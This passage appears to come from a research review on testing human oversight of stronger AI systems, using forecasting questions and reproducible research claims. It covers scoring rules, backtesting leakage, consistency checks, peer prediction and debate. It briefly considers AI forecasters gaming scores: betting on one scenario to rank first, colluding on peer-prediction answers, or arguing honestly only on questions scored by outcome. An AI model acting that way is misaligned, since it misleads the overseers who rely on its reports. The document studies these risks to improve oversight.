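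In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro ruled on each question. If they disagreed, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further ruling. The Gemini agents got the sanctions question wrong. They found no web pages reporting the additions, but few outlets would report every change to a sanctions list, so the lack of reports was weak evidence. For a US attack on Greenland, by contrast, a lack of reports would be good evidence that it hadn't happened. The reliable way to check for sanctions is to search the list itself, but most AI agents struggled with websites that required filling in a form or search box.

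### How often questions and rulings go wrong

An expert forecaster settled a random sample of 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes each. The expert annulled three, meaning they had no clear answer and should not count. Two relied on sources that did not publish the necessary data. More careful wording could not have fixed the third, because a US government shutdown had interrupted data collection.

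From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of their questions are verifiable and unambiguous, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 99%. Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. However, expert forecasters who rated 149 of the AI-written questions considered 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

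The automatic rulings were wrong on four of the 100 questions. Two gave the wrong answer, and two answered questions that the expert had annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9%, with an interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. The agents annulled only five of the full set of 1,499 questions, and the Gemini agents alone would have annulled none. For example, one question asked whether the US transport department would list certain grants on its website during the period. Claude either concluded that it could not verify this or found archived copies of the page, depending on its instructions. Gemini found a suitable "last updated" date on the current page and gave a ruling.

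Human rulings can be wrong too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Polymarket has repeatedly made mistaken or controversial rulings. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar costs 70 cents, the implied probability of the event is about 70%.

Platforms also differ in the topics their users ask about. Polymarket has many questions on sport and cryptocurrency prices, while a smaller site, Manifold, has many personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym that day. Paleka and colleagues examined a version of ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, in which half of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. An overseer's score on any of these question sets may be a poor measure of its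 skill on other topics.

### Two scores that reward honest probabilities

Let $p$ be the forecast probability of "yes", and let $y$ be 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2, \qquad \text{Log} = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

A lower Brier score is better, and so is a logarithmic score closer to zero. Each is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is $q$ but reports $p$. The expected Brier score is

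$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the reported probability, and the second is zero only if $p = q$. Overstating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score.

The expected logarithmic score is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$. As $p$ increases, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{q}{p} - \frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This rate is positive when $p < q$ and negative when $p > q$, so the score is highest at $p = q$.

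Accuracy, which counts a forecast as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, does not reward honesty in this way. A forecaster who believes an event has a 51% chance gets the same score whether they report 51% or 99%.

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get similar Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of zero gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

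Average Brier scores also depend on the mix of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions on events that have a 50% chance and 50 on events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these rates scores about 0.149. Answering all the 5% questions perfectly would improve this to 0.125, but a moderate improvement on the 50% questions, from 0.25 to 0.15, would improve it to about 0.099.

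Another common measure is calibration, which is how closely the forecast probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events given a 10% chance should happen 10% of the time. Good calibration does not require much insight. If 100 cardinals could become pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% each to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but more useful. The second forecast rightly gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

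### Why one outcome proves little

We can check an overseer's verdict on a factual claim against a correct label, but even a correctly resolved question doesn't show whether a forecast of 70% was right. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of a die. The right probability of rolling a six is 1/6, but if a six comes up, a forecaster who said 100% scores better than one who said 1/6.

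Suppose the true chance is 0.7 on every question in a set. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. Their Brier scores are as follows.

| Outcome | Chance | Score for 0.7 | Score for 0.6 | Lead of the better forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.16 | +0.07 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Expected value | | 0.21 | 0.22 | +0.01 |

The better forecaster gets the worse score on 30% of the questions, even if every ruling is correct. An overseer who correctly preferred the forecast of 0.7 would appear wrong just as often.

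The lead takes one of two values that are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is $0.20 \times \sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 0.092. Over $n$ independent questions, the standard error of the average lead is $0.092/\sqrt{n}$. For the expected lead of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.092}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

Even with 340 questions, the observed lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. With 100 questions, the worse forecaster would come out ahead about 12% of the time. If the second forecaster said 0.65 rather than 0.6, the experimenter would need about 1,340 questions instead of 340.

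The calculation assumes that both forecasters answer the same questions. If they answered separate sets, luck in the outcomes would no longer partly cancel out, and each would need about 1,680 questions. Real questions also vary in difficulty. Murphy (2026) found in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* that difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in forecasters' scores, and therefore compared systems only on questions that both had answered.

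Wrong rulings make the problem worse. If 5% of the answers were reversed at random, the recorded answer would be "yes" 68% of the time instead of 70%. The better forecaster's expected lead would shrink from 0.010 to 0.006, and the experimenter would need about 970 questions. A forecaster who knew about the errors would also do better by reporting 0.68 than by honestly reporting 0.70.

Bosse and colleagues found a difference of this size when they tested whether breaking a question into three to five smaller ones helped an AI forecaster. On 500 questions, the forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the new method scored better in 94.4% of the samples, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The new method may also have had a slight advantage, because the research on the smaller questions took place two days later.

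Larger differences are easier to establish. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179, while forecasting the average chance of 29% for every question would have scored about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro came first in every redrawn sample. But the agents that decided the questions' outcomes also ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so shared errors may account for a small part of its lead.

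Treating a market's price as the true probability avoids the noise of single outcomes, and Levy did this when training small models to forecast. But an overseer who copied the market would get a perfect score, while one who correctly spotted a mispriced event would lose marks.

### When questions stand or fall together

The sample-size calculation also assumes that questions are independent, but news often affects many of them at once. A ceasefire in Gaza would have settled many of those 121 questions or changed their odds. If questions come in groups of $m$, and the leads on any two questions in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the experimenter needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many questions. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.25, the requirement doubles, from 340 to about 680.

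Correlation between questions also weakens the incentive to be honest. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in a forecaster who wants the best expected score, but not necessarily in one who wants to come first. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about US policy in 2025. An honest forecaster would allow for either candidate winning the presidential election. One who wanted to come first could assume a particular winner and answer every question accordingly, with roughly even chances of an excellent or a terrible score. When many AI systems with different biases are compared, the top one may have just made the right bet. The winner of a human contest in 2022 admitted that he chose his answers to maximise his chance of winning.

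Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking. For oversight experiments, a thousand questions from one month may therefore be less useful than a few hundred spread over several years.

### Testing forecasters on the past

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers often use *backtesting*. They give a forecaster only the information available on some past date and ask about events that have since happened. They can score the forecasts at once, but the scores are meaningful only if the forecaster has no information from after that date. Paleka and colleagues describe three main ways such information can reach the forecaster.

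The first is training data. Developers publish a model's cutoff date mainly to warn users that its information may be out of date, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in 2023. When the researchers' prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. This may have been a good guess, since newspapers had been discussing a possible visit in October. It is safer to use only events after the model's release.

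Search results are harder to control, because websites change without changing their publication date. A search restricted to January to September 2024 for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, returned a page that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced that October. The ranking of results can also reveal later events, and removing pages that mention those events would not prevent this. A search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

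Murphy used four defences: date filters, an AI model that screened results for later information, limits on the dates in data tools, and a block on the web pages that settled the questions. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that passed. If the leaks were independent, a forecaster that read 40 of these results would have a 45% chance of seeing at least one leak. In some experiments, Levy replaced open search with a tool that showed models Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date.

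The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test is taking place in 2025 and that the question already has an answer can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered this way. Testers can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

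Questions written after the event have a related problem, since news reports mostly cover things that happened. One dataset built from news articles asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand unless they suspected something. Paleka and colleagues judged that over 90% of the dataset's questions were too specific in this way. Simple classifiers could also answer its yes/no questions with more than 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts.

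In an oversight experiment, leakage to the policy makes the capability gap look wider than it is, while leakage to the overseer makes oversight look more effective. Live tests avoid both problems if forecasters answer before the outcome is known.

### Where AI forecasters stand

ForecastBench, a live test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. It takes "dataset questions" from data series such as share prices and "market questions" from forecasting platforms. The institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, found that superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

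The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and Cassi's ranked above them on market questions. But the human forecasts were made in 2024 on different questions, so the comparison relied on statistical adjustments.

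*Not So Fast* (2026), a reply from Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, objected to this frozen baseline. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although earlier experiments had shown that teams do better, and they had rarely updated their forecasts. The company suspected that AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts, for instance, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

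Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 ForecastBench forecasters with the market prices they were given. None beat the market after correction for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. So on these questions, neither the best AI nor the best people have shown much skill beyond the market price. Murphy's backtests gave a similar result for AI. The system did significantly better overall than a baseline of market prices and historical averages, but its lead on market questions alone was within the margin of error.

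Metaculus runs a tournament that avoids the frozen baseline and stops AI systems from copying the human forecasts they are up against. Ten professional forecasters answer new questions each season in private, and the organisers compare their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen on other questions. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{pros}}$ are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, the bots' score on a question is

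$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

The last column of the table turns the average score back into a ratio of probabilities.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability as a share of professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Nearly 100% |

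Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead in the latest season was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). This does not prove that the teams are equal, since the spring comparison, for example, used 99 questions and had a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The result also applies only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in summer. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, compared with nine in spring.

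De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August 2026 AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which both people and bots enter. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In November, Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems.

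Alexander's first open problem is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Resolution gives only part of the answer, because if the Democrats win, people can see whether the market crashes but not whether it would have crashed had they lost.

On ordinary short-term questions, a team of professional forecasters is now about as accurate as the best AI systems, and most other people are probably less accurate. Experimenters can therefore study an overseer weaker than the policy by pairing non-experts with a leading AI forecaster. To study an overseer clearly stronger than the policy, they would need to pair professionals with an older or simpler system.

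## Judging a forecast before the outcome is known

A non-expert who oversees a leading AI forecaster has to decide how far to trust each forecast weeks or months before the outcome is known. If the overseer expresses that decision as a probability, it can be scored later. Suppose the AI gives an event a 70% chance and the overseer, after some checking, lowers this to 50%. The Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25 if the event doesn't happen, and worsens from 0.09 to 0.25 if it does. The average change over many questions shows whether the overseer's checking made the forecasts better.

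Before the outcome is known, the overseer can test whether the policy's forecasts are consistent with each other, make a new forecast with an AI assistant, compare forecasts from several models, or weigh arguments for and against the forecast.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a country will ratify a treaty by June and a 55% chance that it won't, and will bet at those odds. The forecaster would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the country ratifies by June, and 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the forecaster spends $1.15 to get back $1.

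Conditional forecasts have to be consistent too. Suppose a forecaster gives the opposition a 50% chance of winning an election, and a 60% chance of abolishing a certain tax if it wins. The chance that it wins and abolishes the tax should then be 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, but the forecaster gives 40%. A bettor can combine three bets at the forecaster's own odds so that the forecaster loses 10 cents whatever happens, as the table shows.

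| Bet | Wins and abolishes tax | Wins and keeps tax | Loses election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys for $0.40 a ticket paying $1 if the opposition wins and abolishes the tax | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sells for $0.60 a ticket paying $1 if the tax goes, with a refund if the opposition loses | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
| Sells for $0.30 a ticket paying $0.60 if the opposition wins | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

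An overseer who knows nothing about the election can see that at least one of the three probabilities is wrong, though not which one.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed such tests for systems whose answers people cannot check directly. They gave two OpenAI models 380 forecasting questions in several versions and scored each contradiction from 0 to 1. The table shows how often the score exceeded 0.2.

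| Check | Example | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and won't make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question about banana exports get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast men's 100-metre record is never slower in a later year | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Conditional forecasts about two events agree with the unconditional ones | 68.6% | 58.8% |

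GPT-4 did better on every check, but only slightly on Bayes' rule. When the researchers told it to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate fell to 2.9% on negation but rose to 17.3% on paraphrases, and did not change significantly on Bayes' rule. Passing one check is therefore weak evidence that a model's forecasts are consistent in general.

The same approach exposed errors in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. If a position allows only one legal move, the program should give the same evaluation before and after that move. On a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, its two evaluations differed by more than 0.25 in about 0.05% of 400,000 positions. Very strong forecasters' errors may be just as rare, so an overseer may have to search for them deliberately. In another chess test, a targeted search found up to nine times as many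 failures as random sampling.

### Whether inconsistency predicts accuracy

Fluri and colleagues used questions without known outcomes, so they couldn't measure whether less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured this with 242 resolved questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. They built their forecasters from eight language models, with different prompts.

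They measured inconsistency as the profit that a bettor could guarantee against the forecaster under a logarithmic scoring rule. If $p$ is the forecast for an event and $p'$ the forecast for its negation, this profit is

$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-p')} + \sqrt{(1-p)p'}\right)$$

The measure is zero when the two forecasts add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 miss that sum by 0.10 and give about 0.01. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss it by 0.10 but give about 0.06, because the logarithmic rule penalises errors near certainty more heavily.

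The next table shows the correlation between forecasters' average inconsistency and their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecasts, as in the election example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| The chance of "A or B" is compatible with the chances of A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
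| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is for the best of ten checks on a small group of forecasters. The researchers left out forecasters that did worse than assigning 50% to every question, because including them would have made the link look stronger. Part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. However, the models' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated less strongly with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional check seems to have been more informative than the exam.

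A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. One that gives 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks, although it fails the conditional check. One that forecasts a near-certain election win for the wrong party can pass all the checks if its other forecasts are consistent with that one. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%. A forecaster that gives the event 90% and its negation 10% is consistent, but its expected Brier score is 0.73, where lower is better. A forecaster that gives the event 20% and its negation 90% is inconsistent, but its forecast for the event has an expected score of 0.10.

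Paleka and colleagues also tried removing contradictions from the forecasts of a small OpenAI model. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used to remove the contradictions, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks. So the checks are probably most informative about forecasters that nobody has adjusted to pass them. For longer-term use, the researchers published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. It is unknown whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over such periods, because the resolved questions all closed within a few months.

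An overseer can also check how a forecast changes while the model reasons. If the direction of the next change is predictable, the forecaster should already have made it. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured this predictability by fitting a line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \varepsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the earlier probability and $\Delta b$ the change. A positive $\beta_1$ means that high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, as if the model were talking itself into its first opinion. When six language models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, $\beta_1$ was positive for every combination of model and prompt, and averaged 0.037.

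Higher values were associated with worse Brier scores. But even at a value of zero, the typical Brier score was only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by always forecasting 50%. The association therefore comes from very poor forecasters and may not hold for today's best ones. A forecaster that never revised its forecasts would also get a perfect value of zero.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

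People can use an AI assistant to make their own forecasts instead of testing the policy's. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI-Augmented Predictions* with 991 people recruited online. In November 2023, each participant forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe that month.

One group had an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters. A second group's assistant used the same model, but with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. The second assistant's own forecasts were much worse than the first's. For example, its figure for Mediterranean arrivals was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the first assistant. The control group had a weaker model that would not make forecasts.

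The table shows each group's average error, adjusted for differences in scale between the questions, and the error of each group's median forecast. The researchers decided to leave out a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power only after seeing the results.

| Assistant | Individual error | Without the Bitcoin question | Error of the median forecast | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
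| Weaker model (control) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Good assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Deliberately poor assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, individual error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the poor one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. The Bitcoin question accounts for much of the poor assistant's success. Many people gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin, while those with the poor assistant gave much higher answers. Without this question, error was 41% lower with the good assistant and 29% lower with the poor one.

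It is unclear why a poor assistant helped. It may have given a number of roughly the right size to people who had no idea of the answer. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, points out that the experiment does not isolate the cause. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show that either assistant was better than none.

The median forecasts are more worrying for oversight that combines several people's judgements. Without the Bitcoin question, people with the poor assistant were individually more accurate than the control group, but the error of their median forecast was nearly twice as large. A shared assistant probably pushes people's errors in the same direction, so they cancel out less than the errors of people working separately. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for signs that language models' errors had spread to human forecasters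 on Metaculus and found none, but these forecasters were experienced and had not been randomly assigned to use AI.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) compared people who had AI help with the AI working alone. Seventy-eight adults in teams of three discussed questions from Polymarket, and then each person gave their forecasts. People without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147. The four language models averaged 0.055 on their own, and the market's prices scored 0.035.

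Ming then sorted the 42 people who had AI help by how they had used it. Twenty-four mostly adopted the model's answer and scored 0.104. Nine used the model to confirm a guess they already had and scored 0.317, which is worse than forecasting 50% for everything. The other nine questioned the model, developed their reasoning with it and scored 0.038. Ming describes this last group as matching or beating the market, although its score was slightly worse than the market's. The average score for all 42 was about 0.136, so AI help made little difference overall, and most people would have done better by copying the model exactly.

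This was a pilot study, and the differences between the groups may not be due to how people used the model. The nine successful forecasters also scored higher on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and reasoning. But the poor results of those who sought confirmation fit the earlier finding that research can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

### Predicting other forecasters

An overseer with several forecasters can learn something from how well they predict each other. *Peer prediction* rewards a person or model for information that helps predict others' answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate the idea with a puzzle in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does the smaller circle make?

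The correct answer is four, not the obvious three, because travelling around the larger circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will answer three, while someone who believes the answer is three will expect others to agree. An overseer who can't solve the puzzle can therefore favour the person who correctly predicts the other's answer but whose own answer the other fails to predict.

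This rule assumes that people answer honestly, start with the same beliefs and update them rationally. It is also easy to exploit, because a forecaster can predict the others honestly but answer its own question at random, so that nobody can predict its answer.

To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues suggest that forecasters give only their answers. Other models, which act as readers, then use each answer to predict the rest. If $P_c(b \mid a)$ is the probability that reader $c$ gives to forecaster $b$'s answer after seeing forecaster $a$'s, then $a$'s score is

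$$e_a = \sum_b \sum_c P_c(b \mid a)$$

Random answers would earn little because they would not help the readers. But the scheme may fail to reward private information. Suppose only one forecaster has found a court document showing that a company is about to default. A forecast based on the document would prove right, but it would be of little help in predicting the others' answers, so the forecaster gains nothing by using the document. Forecasters could also agree on a common answer in advance. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large and varied groups to reduce both problems, but acknowledge that this is not a robust solution.

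Models that make the same mistake can predict each other's forecasts well, even without an agreement to coordinate. To measure how much this matters, an experimenter could rank forecasters by their peer scores before the outcomes are known, then check whether the ranking matches their Brier scores after the questions resolve.

### Paying for arguments in advance

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, looks for oversight methods in the ways people have discovered new truths. One way is to see which ideas work in experiments and practical problems, which he compares to training AI on results. Another is peer review, which resembles training a model to satisfy a judge, and he puts debate in the same category. He is sceptical of this approach because entire scientific fields have rewarded publishable findings that later failed to replicate.

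Hubinger thinks much scientific progress comes instead from people who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find. The AI equivalent would be to let a model think for a long time and then train it on what it learned. Finally, markets let people profit from being right before everyone else knows it. An inventor can raise money today for an idea that will take ten years to prove, if investors expect it to work. The investors' profits still depend on the eventual result, so the market provides part of that signal early.

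*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a way to apply this to AI. One model predicts what a human judge will believe after reading all the arguments on a question. A second model earns a reward for arguments that change the prediction. The process ends when no further argument would change it much. Ideally, the prediction then accounts for every argument that would persuade the judge, including replies to misleading ones.

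On a forecasting question, the reward can depend on the outcome instead of the judge's opinion. Suppose an argument moves the forecast from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A logarithmic market would pay

$$R = y\log\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-y)\log\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

An argument that raises the forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 receives a reward of about 0.41 if the event happens and about -0.41 if it doesn't. When several arguments move the forecast in turn, their rewards add up to the reward for the whole change, so each is credited with its own contribution.

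Scoring a forecast against the outcome means that training has to wait until the outcome is known. Using the judge's later opinion as $y$ avoids the delay, but the forecast then inherits the judge's errors. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%, and a misleading argument would persuade the judge that the chance is 80%. Moving the forecast from 0.3 to 0.8 would match the judge's opinion exactly and raise the score against that opinion by about 0.53, but it would lower the average score against the outcome by about 0.58.

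People change their minds in ways a model could learn to predict. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias*, people put the probability that a language model's answer was correct at about 0.53 before talking to the model and 0.81 afterwards, although it was right only 75% of the time. The questions were factual rather than forecasts, but a market in people's later opinions would have rewarded predicting this overconfidence too.

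The Foretold experiment had a similar weakness, because it paid forecasters to predict one researcher's verdicts. One possible remedy is to ask about many events, wait for the outcomes of a randomly chosen few and score those forecasts against them, and score the rest by the judge's opinion. This would penalise some arguments that exploit the judge, but a model that could tell which questions would be scored by outcome might argue honestly only on those.

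### The missing debate experiment

A brief search found no published experiment that used resolved questions to test whether debate or consultancy helps a weaker judge make more accurate forecasts, though two studies come close.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered two-option questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person paid to persuade them. A third of the questions in the pool were forecasts, and the rest were trivia and questions designed to mislead. The persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and for the wrong one on the others.

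People chose the answer Claude argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but if half of the attempts were misleading, people would have been right about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human persuader. These figures combine all question types, so they do not show the effect on forecasts alone.

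In the study by He and colleagues, two copies of a model debated resolved forecasting questions. Most tests of step-by-step reasoning had shown a statistically significant drift in the probabilities towards the first opinion, but the debates did not. The researchers did not compare a weaker judge's forecasts with and without the debate.

Carro and colleagues provide a useful template for the missing experiment. Each judge in their study gave an answer and a confidence rating, read a debate with three short turns per side, and then answered again. An experiment on forecasts could work as follows:

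1. Choose several hundred questions that will resolve within a few months and cover unrelated topics.
2. Ask non-experts for a probability on each question before they receive any help.
3. Randomly assign them to different kinds of help: more time alone, the policy's forecast without reasons, the policy's forecast with its arguments, or a debate between two copies of the policy.
4. Record a second probability from each person, and the policy's own forecast, before anyone knows the outcome.
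5. Compare the Brier scores once the questions resolve.

The experiment needs the group that sees only the policy's forecast and the group that gets only more time. If debate improves people's scores only as much as seeing the forecast does, people may just be moving their forecasts towards those of a better forecaster. The experiment should also use a simple average of the person's first forecast and the policy's as a baseline. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a language model that read the reasoning from several forecasting attempts and then gave its own forecast did worse than the average of those attempts.

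Counting how often judges pick the winning side, as in debates about facts, would not be enough because it doesn't measure how confident the judge is. If an event has a 70% chance, a debate that raises the judge's estimate from 70% to 95% leaves the count unchanged but worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.27.

The experiment needs several hundred questions because luck in the outcomes can hide a small improvement. Asking more people about each question would reduce the noise in their judgements but not the effect of luck.

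Repeating the experiment with policies of different strength could measure the effect of the capability gap. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that stronger debaters led to more accurate AI judges across a range of tasks, but it did not establish whether this applies to human judges of forecasts. The policies should include a deliberately poor forecaster, like the one Schoenegger and colleagues used, because otherwise a group that always follows a good policy would look like good overseers.

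## Testing oversight on research claims that can be reproduced

Research claims often come with data, code or a description of the method, so other people can check them. An experimenter can then score overseers against the results of those checks. But there are several ways to check a study, and each establishes something different.

Suppose a study reports that a tutoring programme raised pupils' test scores by four points. Another researcher could try *reproduction*, which means running the study's code on its original data to see whether it gives four points again. A *robustness check* means changing the analysis in a reasonable way, for example by leaving out one unusual school, to see whether the effect survives. *Replication* means collecting new data, in this case by running the programme with other pupils. If someone has already found a definite mistake in the study, such as code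 that matched some pupils to the wrong scores, the experimenter can test whether an overseer finds it too.

### What each check costs and leaves open

Reproducing a study is usually cheap if the authors have shared their materials. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta et al., 2026) cites an average cost of about $365 per study at ten leading economics journals. The American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on similar checks for its own journals.

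| Check | Cost | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Hundreds of dollars per study | Whether the data and the analysis are sound |
| Robustness | Some hours of a skilled analyst's time, once the code runs | Which changes are reasonable, and how many of them a result has to survive |
| Replication | Often about as much as the original study | Whether a failure is due to chance, different conditions or a false original |
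| Known error | Little, if the authors or a journal have already admitted it | Whether the paper has other errors, and whether its conclusion is false |

A result can be reproduced perfectly and still be wrong, because rerunning the code repeats any errors in it. Brodeur and colleagues reproduced the main results of twelve published studies after only small adjustments, such as correcting file locations, yet some of the studies had coding errors serious enough to affect their claims.

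Replication comes closest to asking whether the effect exists, but a failed replication does not show that the original finding was false. Let $\pi$ be the share of original findings that are real, $w$ the chance that a replication detects a real effect, and $\alpha$ the chance that it seems to find an effect that does not exist. The probability that a finding is real even though its replication failed is

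$$\frac{\pi(1-w)}{\pi(1-w) + (1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}$$

If half of the findings are real, $w$ is 80% and $\alpha$ is 5%, this comes to 0.10/0.575, or about 17%. If the replications are smaller and $w$ is only 50%, it is about 34%. This calculation covers only failures due to chance. A replication might also fail because the tutoring programme works in one country and not in another.

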